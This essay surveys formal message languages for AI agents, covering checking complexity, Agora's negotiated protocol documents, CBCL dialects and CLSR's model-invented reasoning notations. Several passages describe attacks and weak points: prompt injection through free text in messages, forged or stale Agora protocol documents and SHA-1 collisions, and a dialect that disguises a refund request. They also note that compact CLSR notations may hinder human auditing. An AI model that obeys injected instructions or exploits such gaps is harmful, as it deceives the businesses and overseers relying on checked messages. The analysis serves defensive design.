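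This works because Datalog rules can't introduce new objects. Levesque and Brachman point out that similar rules with functions are undecidable. For example, a function for "the receipt of x" also produces the receipt of the receipt, and so on without end. Datalog rules also can't conclude that one of two payments is the duplicate without saying which, and the plain version can't express "no approval exists".

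In *first-order logic*, the shop can require an approver for every refund without naming anyone, and can combine this with "or" and "not". If a conclusion follows from a set of first-order statements, a systematic search eventually finds a proof. If it doesn't follow, the search may run forever, and no algorithm can decide every case. Levesque and Brachman add that using English doesn't avoid this problem, because anything people can express in first-order logic they can also express in English.

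### Does more expressiveness always make checking harder?

Adding to a language can never make its worst case easier, because any method that answers a question for every statement in the larger language also answers it for every statement in the smaller one. But an addition doesn't have to make the question much harder. Brachman and Levesque extended their smaller language with minimum counts and chains of attributes, so that a description could cover customers with at least two refunds across all their orders. They reported that subsumption remained tractable.

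How hard a message is to check also depends on what B asks about it. B can test the first-order approval rule against the shop's records by looking for an approver for each refund, but whether the rule follows from other rules in every possible shop is undecidable. With Datalog, B can quickly work out which orders a set of rules lets it refund, but no algorithm can always tell whether two sets of rules would allow the same refunds for all possible records.

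A can also do the difficult part by sending a formal proof that its claim follows from the shop's rules. B then only has to check the steps, even when the claim is in first-order logic, and the time this takes depends on the length of the proof. A may need a very long time to find a proof, though, and no algorithm can calculate from the claim alone how long the shortest one might be.

Checking evidence takes even less work when the claim is about an event. B can quickly check a signed record that an employee approved order 81 if it trusts whoever made the record, but it cannot establish the approval by reasoning from the refund policy.

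Worst-case response time may also be the wrong standard. Doyle and Patil (1991), in *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*, objected that languages restricted in the way Levesque and Brachman proposed are too weak for general use, and that designers should weigh a service's usefulness as well as its worst-case response time. Levesque and Brachman had considered letting a program answer "unknown" when its time runs out, but rejected this because users couldn't know in advance which questions it would answer, and a robot that has to act can't depend on such a service. An "unknown" is less of a problem when the decision is about a refund, because B can pass the unsettled case to a person.

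A designer can also let a message carry rich content and check only its outer structure. *µACP* (Mallick and Chebolu, 2026) describes a protocol for small devices in which each message has an 8-byte header, one of four verbs, up to 1,024 bytes of labeled options and a payload of up to 65,535 bytes. A receiver can immediately check the verb and the lengths. The payload can be any sequence of bytes, including a paragraph of English, so these checks establish nothing about what A claims in it.

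Mallick and Chebolu also claim that their four verbs (ping, tell, ask and observe) can express every FIPA protocol that has finitely many states and limited nesting. But the receiver still has to understand some of the original labels, because their translation of performatives such as "forward" and "proxy" moves those labels into the options. The conclusion of their proof is also only that every exchange the FIPA protocol allows has an equivalent in µACP, not that µACP prevents the exchanges the FIPA protocol forbids.

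Free text can also undo the protection of a strict format. O'Connor argues that CBCL helps against prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in a message, because the parser always separates definitions from content. But a CBCL message can contain a string of ordinary English, and once B's model reads it, the grammar no longer limits what the model does next.

If B gets no proof or evidence from A, it faces these limits:

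| Language | What it can express | What an algorithm can decide | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular format | Fixed patterns of fields | Whether a message fits, and whether one format includes another | One pass with fixed memory |
| Deterministic context-free format | Nesting to any depth | Whether a message fits, and whether two formats are the same | One pass with a stack |
| General context-free format | Nesting, including ambiguous wording | Whether a message fits | Up to the cube of the length |
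| Context-sensitive format | Rules that link distant parts, such as totals | Whether a message fits | Exponential time in the worst case, often little for one particular rule |
| Unrestricted format | Any condition that a program can confirm | Nothing in general, but a search confirms every valid message | No limit |
| Finite-state machines, limited queues | Exchanges with a limited number of unread messages | Whether a deadlock is possible | Grows exponentially with the queue limit |
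| Finite-state machines, unlimited queues | Exchanges with any number of unread messages | Whether one exchange has followed the rules so far, but not whether a deadlock is possible | Small for each message |
| Session types | Exchanges in which one participant makes each choice | Whether a program follows its part | A type check |
| Charts with owned decisions | The same, for a fixed group of participants | Whether a workflow is well typed, which guarantees that it can't deadlock | A type check and extra control messages |
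| Descriptions without RESTR | "And", "all" and "some" | Subsumption | The square of the length |
| Descriptions with RESTR | The same, for restricted attributes | Subsumption | Exponential time in the worst case |
| Propositional logic | "And", "or" and "not" about named cases | Whether a conclusion follows | Exponential time in the worst case |
| Datalog | General rules and chains, without "or" in conclusions | Whether a conclusion follows from given facts | Polynomial in the number of facts, for fixed rules |
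| First-order logic | General rules, "or", "not" and unnamed individuals | Whether a rule holds in given records, but not whether it follows from other rules | Polynomial in the number of records, for a fixed rule |

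## Can agents extend or invent a language and keep the checks?

Whichever formal language the shop picks, its designers have to choose the vocabulary in advance, and eventually an agent will need a word they left out. Suppose the shop starts offering store credit instead of refunds. A's record allows the action "refund" but not "credit", so A can only put the offer in the free-text note, where no program can check it.

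The shop can add "credit" to its own schema and update both agents, but it can't update the software of a bank or a supplier. In a 2025 draft, O'Connor describes a warehouse robot that sends `load-battery` to a charging station that recognizes only `charge`. The exchange stops until a person steps in. KQML let communities add performatives, but people had to agree on them outside the language, and no formal rule limited what they added.

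In three designs, the agents extend or invent the language themselves. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) presents Agora, in which agents agree on written descriptions of new message formats. In O'Connor's language, CBCL, agents send each other definitions of new words. *When LLMs Develop Languages* (Pei, Huang and Wang, 2026) presents CLSR, in which models invent compact notations for reasoning.

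| Design | Who may add vocabulary | What the design checks or selects for | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agora | Any agents that agree on a document | The receiver's copy is the document the sender named | Whether each agent's code follows the document |
| CBCL | Any agent that sends a definition | The definition stays within fixed limits | Whether the new word does what its name suggests |
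| CLSR | Models, in a search before use | Correct answers and few tokens | Whether the steps are right or readable |

### Written agreements in Agora

Marro and colleagues start from three goals they consider hard to combine. A *versatile* format can carry many kinds of message, an *efficient* one takes few resources to process and send, and a *portable* one takes developers little work to support. A standard banking interface is efficient and fairly portable but covers only banking. Semantic Web formats can describe almost anything, but developers have to program each vocabulary into their agents. With language models, agents can exchange messages about almost anything in English without this programming, but every message then requires a resource-intensive model call and may be ambiguous.

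They call this the Agent Communication Trilemma. It is a generalization from examples, not a theorem. Agora addresses the trilemma by having agents use existing standards for very common exchanges, English for rare ones, and formats they have agreed on themselves for those in between.

Such an agreement is a *protocol document*, a plain-text description of the messages and what they mean. A sender identifies the document by its hash, lists at least one place to download it, and puts the message itself in a third field. A receiver that doesn't have the document downloads it, computes its hash and compares it with the sender's. It can then have its language model handle the message or write a *routine*, ordinary code that handles all later messages of this kind. For a message in English, the sender leaves the hash field empty.

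In the first demonstration, one agent manages bookings for guided tours of London and warns customers of heavy rain. It asks a second agent for the forecast, at first in English. After a while the tour agent proposes a JSON request with a date and a location, and a reply with temperature, precipitation and weather condition. The weather agent accepts and specifies that dates have the form year-month-day, temperatures are in degrees Celsius, precipitation is in millimeters, and the condition is "sunny", "cloudy", "rainy" or "snowy". The tour agent agrees, and each agent writes a routine.

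This took three messages and produced a format that a program can validate. But the document doesn't define a reply for a date with no forecast, and the location can be any text, so "Springfield" is still ambiguous. A human designer could have made the same omissions, but here no person reviewed the document before the agents used it.

The negotiation and the two routines cost $0.043 in model calls, while an exchange in English cost $0.020 on average, so the agreement saved money overall by the third use.

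The larger demonstration had 85 assistants and 15 servers, which offered services such as taxis, hotel rooms and food. The agents used GPT-4o, Llama 3 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now old models. An assistant looked for an existing document after three exchanges of the same kind with a server and negotiated a new one after five. For 1,000 requests, the model calls cost $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 with English alone. English messages still made up 54% of Agora's cost. Checking whether existing documents were suitable accounted for 22%, writing routines for 17% and negotiation for 6%.

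Marro and colleagues describe the network as self-organizing. When an assistant ordered food, for example, the restaurant's agent contacted a delivery service, which asked a traffic agent about the roads. The agents worked out the message formats themselves, but the researchers had decided which servers could contact each other and when agents should negotiate. The comparison covers only cost, not whether the two networks fulfilled the requests equally well.

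### What the hash leaves open

Suppose A and B negotiate a document for store credit that says "amount in the shop's currency". A's routine could send dollars while B's reads cents, even though their copies of the document have the same hash. Each routine is a model's translation of English into code, so it can be unfaithful in the same ways as a formalized policy. The agents could put a schema and test cases in the document, but Agora doesn't require either.

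Agora also lets agents return to English when a routine fails. This keeps the exchange going, but routines are more likely to fail on unusual messages, which are often the ones the shop most wants to check. For payments, B should instead refuse the message or pass it to a person.

Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026), in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, looked for twelve weaknesses in Agora, MCP, A2A and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), and rated each by how easily an attacker could exploit it and how much damage could follow. Agora and MCP generally had the worst ratings. Agora lets agents choose their own names without proving who they are. It also doesn't require anyone to sign a protocol document, so an attacker can publish a false one, and agents may pass it on.

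The hash limits this attack but doesn't prevent it. If A names a document and an attacker replaces the copy at the download address, B detects the change by comparing hashes. But if the attacker writes the document and sends B its hash, the hashes match. The published specification also uses SHA-1, and in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A dishonest author could therefore prepare two versions of a document that both pass the check.

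Old documents are another risk. Suppose the shop's first document for store credit has no field for an approval, and a later one adds the field. If an agent sends the old hash and B still has the old routine, B accepts a request without an approval. The shop can prevent this by keeping its own list of permitted hashes and removing outdated ones, but then someone at the shop has to review each new document.

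Anbiaee and colleagues based their ratings on the protocols' designs because there are few public deployments to study. Their only experiment concerns MCP. The ratings therefore show where Agora lacks a safeguard but don't measure how often attacks succeed. Anbiaee and colleagues also describe a possible later use of Agora as one of the options in the ANP layer where agents negotiate which protocol to use.

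### New words as messages in CBCL

CBCL takes its name from a proposal for a "Common Business Communication Language" that John McCarthy published in 1982. He wanted programs that could at first only order goods by stock number to be able to ask about specifications and prices later. In O'Connor's version, an agent starts with eight core performatives, such as `tell`, `ask` and `reply`. It can add a *dialect*, a named set of new performatives, by sending an ordinary CBCL message. A dialect for store credit could look like this:

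```
(meta (define shop-credit (cbcl) @shop
  (:resource-requirements
    ((max-depth 16) (max-expansion-size 4096) (verification-time 1000)))
  (extend give-credit (order amount)
    (ask @agent-B
      (credit-request :order order :amount amount)))
  (:examples
    (give-credit 81 12000)
    (ask @agent-B (credit-request :order 81 :amount 12000)))))
```

The `extend` part is a template. Once B has installed the dialect, A can send the shorter message below, and B's software fills in the template:

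```
A sends:        (lang shop-credit (give-credit 81 12000))
B expands it:   (ask @agent-B (credit-request :order 81 :amount 12000))
```

B checks three limits before it installs a dialect:

| Limit | Rule | What B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| No recursion | A new word can't appear in its own template, directly or through other words | `bomb`, defined as `(bomb (bomb x))` |
| Bounded resources | Nesting of at most 64 levels, expansions of at most 8,192 characters, and at most one second for verification | A dialect that declares higher limits |
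| Protected core | A dialect can't redefine the eight core performatives | A new meaning for `tell` |

B also enforces the size limits each time it expands a message, and it expands each message only once.

O'Connor proved in Lean that the parser always halts and accepts exactly the messages that the formal grammar allows. Other proofs cover the three limits. The main theorem is that the whole language stays deterministic context-free however many dialects an agent installs. Combining two deterministic context-free languages can produce one that isn't deterministic. CBCL avoids this by requiring the word `lang` and the dialect's name before any new word, which determ
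ines which rules the parser applies. The proof therefore assumes that no two of an agent's dialects have the same name. B rejects a new dialect if it has the same name as an existing one but different content.

The three checks don't cover what a word means. A supplier's agent could send B a dialect in which `check-order` expands into a request for a refund. The template is short, isn't recursive, and doesn't change the core performatives, so it passes all three. B should therefore apply its rules on amounts and approvals to the expanded message.

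Before B tells others that it supports a dialect, it should expand each example in the definition and compare the result with the author's. This catches software that fills in templates incorrectly, but a dishonest author can supply examples that match a harmful template. Following Singh, O'Connor treats installing a dialect as a public commitment to use its words as defined. The receiver still needs to know whose definitions to accept. Dialects can carry signatures, but CBCL doesn't specify how agents get keys or what happens when a key is revoked.

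A template also can't add a new ability. If B's software has no procedure for `credit-request`, B can install the dialect and expand the message but can't give the customer credit. The charging station can learn that `load-battery` means `charge` because it already knows how to charge. A developer or a model has to write code for a new ability, as in Agora.

A template also can't make one field depend on another, add up a list of any length, or check that a reply belongs to an earlier message. A CBCL dialect therefore can't limit a credit to what the customer paid. O'Connor accepts this restriction to keep the attack surface small and leaves such rules to each agent's own software.

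### How a dialect spreads

The 2025 draft promised proofs that dialects are safe and that they *converge*, meaning that each dialect eventually spreads to every reachable agent willing to install it. The 2026 paper's Lean proofs cover safety but not convergence. For convergence, O'Connor relies on existing theory about gossip, in which each agent passes news to others. In a fully connected network, the number of rounds needed to reach every agent grows only logarithmically with the number of agents.

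O'Connor also simulated networks of 10 to 500 agents in which each transmission succeeded with a probability of 0.8. A dialect reached all 100 agents of one network in about three rounds. Shops, banks and suppliers don't form a fully connected network, and many would install a stranger's dialect only after a review, so these results are weak evidence of how quickly a dialect would spread among them. Convergence also wouldn't make agents agree on one word for store credit, because two rival dialects could each reach everyone.

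The language has a working implementation, but O'Connor reports no experiment in which language models wrote dialects or used them to complete a task. The implementation includes a library of about 11,000 lines in the programming language Rust and a slower parser generated from the Lean proofs. There is also a draft internet standard. O'Connor tested that the Rust parser accepts and rejects the same inputs as the Lean one, but didn't prove the Rust code correct. The Rust code processes a simple message in under 400 billionths of a second and a new definition in about a millionth. Five example dialects, with 37 performatives for tasks such as farming and email, pass the checks.

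### What a ranking by grammar measures

O'Connor ranks agent protocols by the class of grammar needed to handle their messages and puts CBCL in the simplest class of any. The comparison treats the older languages as unevenly as it treats MCP. KQML and FIPA-ACL use the same kind of nested brackets as CBCL, and O'Connor acknowledges that their outer layer is deterministic context-free. They rank lower because they don't restrict the language of the content. But CBCL's own examples include `(tell @bob "The meeting is at 3pm")`, where the quoted part can be any text at all. Judged by the outer form alone, the ranking changes:

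| Messages | O'Connor's class | Class of the outer form alone |
|---|---|---|
| CBCL | Deterministic context-free | Deterministic context-free |
| KQML and FIPA-ACL | Context-free | Deterministic context-free |
| MCP | Unrestricted | Deterministic context-free |
| Free text between language models | Unrestricted | Regular |

Free text ranks as simplest because every text is valid, so a program can accept it without reading it. That is no reason to prefer it, because a grammar class describes only how hard it is to recognize a valid message. If the ranking also counted what a receiver's model does with the content, none of the four would have an upper limit on its complexity.

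CBCL's real advantage over KQML and FIPA-ACL is that a receiver can check a new definition before using it.

### Notations that models invent

People can still read the formats that Agora's agents write and those written for CBCL. In CLSR, Pei and colleagues instead let models design notations for efficiency. Language models often solve problems by writing out their reasoning in English, and CLSR replaces this with shorter symbolic steps. Its "agents" are separate calls to a language model, not programs run by different organizations.

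Each notation has a *language card*, a text of 500 to 2,000 tokens with five parts: a list of symbols, a simple grammar, rules for using them, the reasoning step each symbol stands for, and a record of the notation's accuracy, cost and typical failures. One card for mathematics uses `Eq` for an equation, `St1` and `St2` for steps, and `An` for the answer. A model develops the cards in a loop:

1. It reads training questions with worked solutions and writes a first set of cards, 100 by default.
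2. It uses each card to answer new training questions.
3. The software keeps correct answers and prefers those with the fewest tokens.
4. The model reads these answers with the cards behind them, and writes improved or combined cards.

The best cards also pass unchanged into the next generation. Pei and colleagues use the set from the fifth generation. The whole search takes several days on eight GPUs.

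For each new question, the model reads short descriptions of the cards and chooses a plan. It can use one card, answer with several cards and take a vote, or pass the problem from one notation to another. To find the acceleration of a 2-kilogram mass under a force of 10 newtons, the model could write `a = F/m` in a call with a physics card, then insert the numbers in a call with an algebra card.

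Pei and colleagues report that CLSR uses three to six times fewer generated tokens than reasoning in English. Their main results, for four models on seven sets of questions, are more modest:

| Questions | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, professional knowledge | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 3.3 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
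| GSM8K, school mathematics | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 2.7 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| AIME, harder competition mathematics | 1.6 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| ScienceQA, school science | 2.8 | 4.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| HotpotQA, facts from several articles | 2.3 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

Each number is the factor by which CLSR reduced the number of tokens generated. The factor was at least three in 12 of the 28 cases and always below six. Accuracy changed little; the largest loss was 3.7 percentage points, for the DeepSeek model on AIME.

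These counts leave out the tokens of the card, which the model has to read. When Pei and colleagues counted them at a reduced rate, assuming the server stores and reuses them, token use still fell by a factor of about 2.7 for Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Pro and 3.1 on MATH-500. Much of the saving comes simply from brevity. On GPQA, Qwen3-8B generated 228 tokens both with CLSR and with Sketch-of-Thought, an earlier method for short reasoning, though it was more accurate with CLSR (47.7% compared with 45.2%).

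### Does anything select for a form that others can check?

CLSR selects for correct answers and few tokens, neither of which shows whether another party can read or check the steps. Pei and colleagues say that messages must follow the card's grammar, but a grammatical message can still contain a false calculation.

One of their own examples shows what this permits. The question is how many ways eight people can sit around a table if no two of three particular people sit next to each other. The model's short solution amounts to this:

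```
total = (8 − 1)!              = 5,040
fix   = (8 − 3 − 1)!          = 24
gap   = 8 − 3                 = 5
ways  = total × fix × gap     = 604,800
Answer given by the model:      1,440
```

The answer of 1,440 is correct, since the other five people can sit in 24 ways and the three can then take separate gaps between them in 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 ways. But the solution's steps don't lead to it. A calculator could have found the mismatch, more easily here than in a page of English, yet the paper presents the solution as a success because the answer is correct.

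The cards can also contain errors. The card the model chose for a science question includes a worked example in which 2 grams of hydrogen and 32 grams of oxygen produce 36 grams of water, 2 grams more than the ingredients weigh. The mathematics card's examples use `At` for the area of both a triangle and a trapezoid. The model may still reach the right answer with such a card, but an outsider who relied on it could misread a message.

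The notations remain partly readable because the models learned from human mathematics and abbreviations, but nothing in the search preserves that readability. Even another model may have trouble with them. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GPQA fell from 47.7% to 42.1% when it used cards that the smaller Qwen3-4B had developed, though larger models lost little or no accuracy with cards from Qwen3-8B.

Pei and colleagues acknowledge that compact notation may make human auditing harder. They suggest having a smaller model write a readable explanation of the result. That explanation would be another model translation, and it could make the seating solution sound convincing while omitting that the solution's steps don't produce its answer.

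A notation that others can check need not use many more tokens. Pei and colleagues also tested a method in which the model writes a short program and ordinary software runs it. With Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, this method used 113 tokens and gave 92.1% correct answers, while CLSR used 90 tokens and gave 92.8%. On MATH-500, the program method used 375 tokens to CLSR's 257 and was slightly more accurate. They consider it an advantage that CLSR needs no software to run its output, but a receiver could rerun the program to check whether the answer follows from it.

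A modified CLSR could also select only notations that a fixed parser can read and solutions whose arithmetic a program confirms. It would then reject the seating solution despite its correct answer. Pei and colleagues didn't test such a rule, so its effect on token use and accuracy is unknown. Any such check would also miss messages that agents exchange through other channels.
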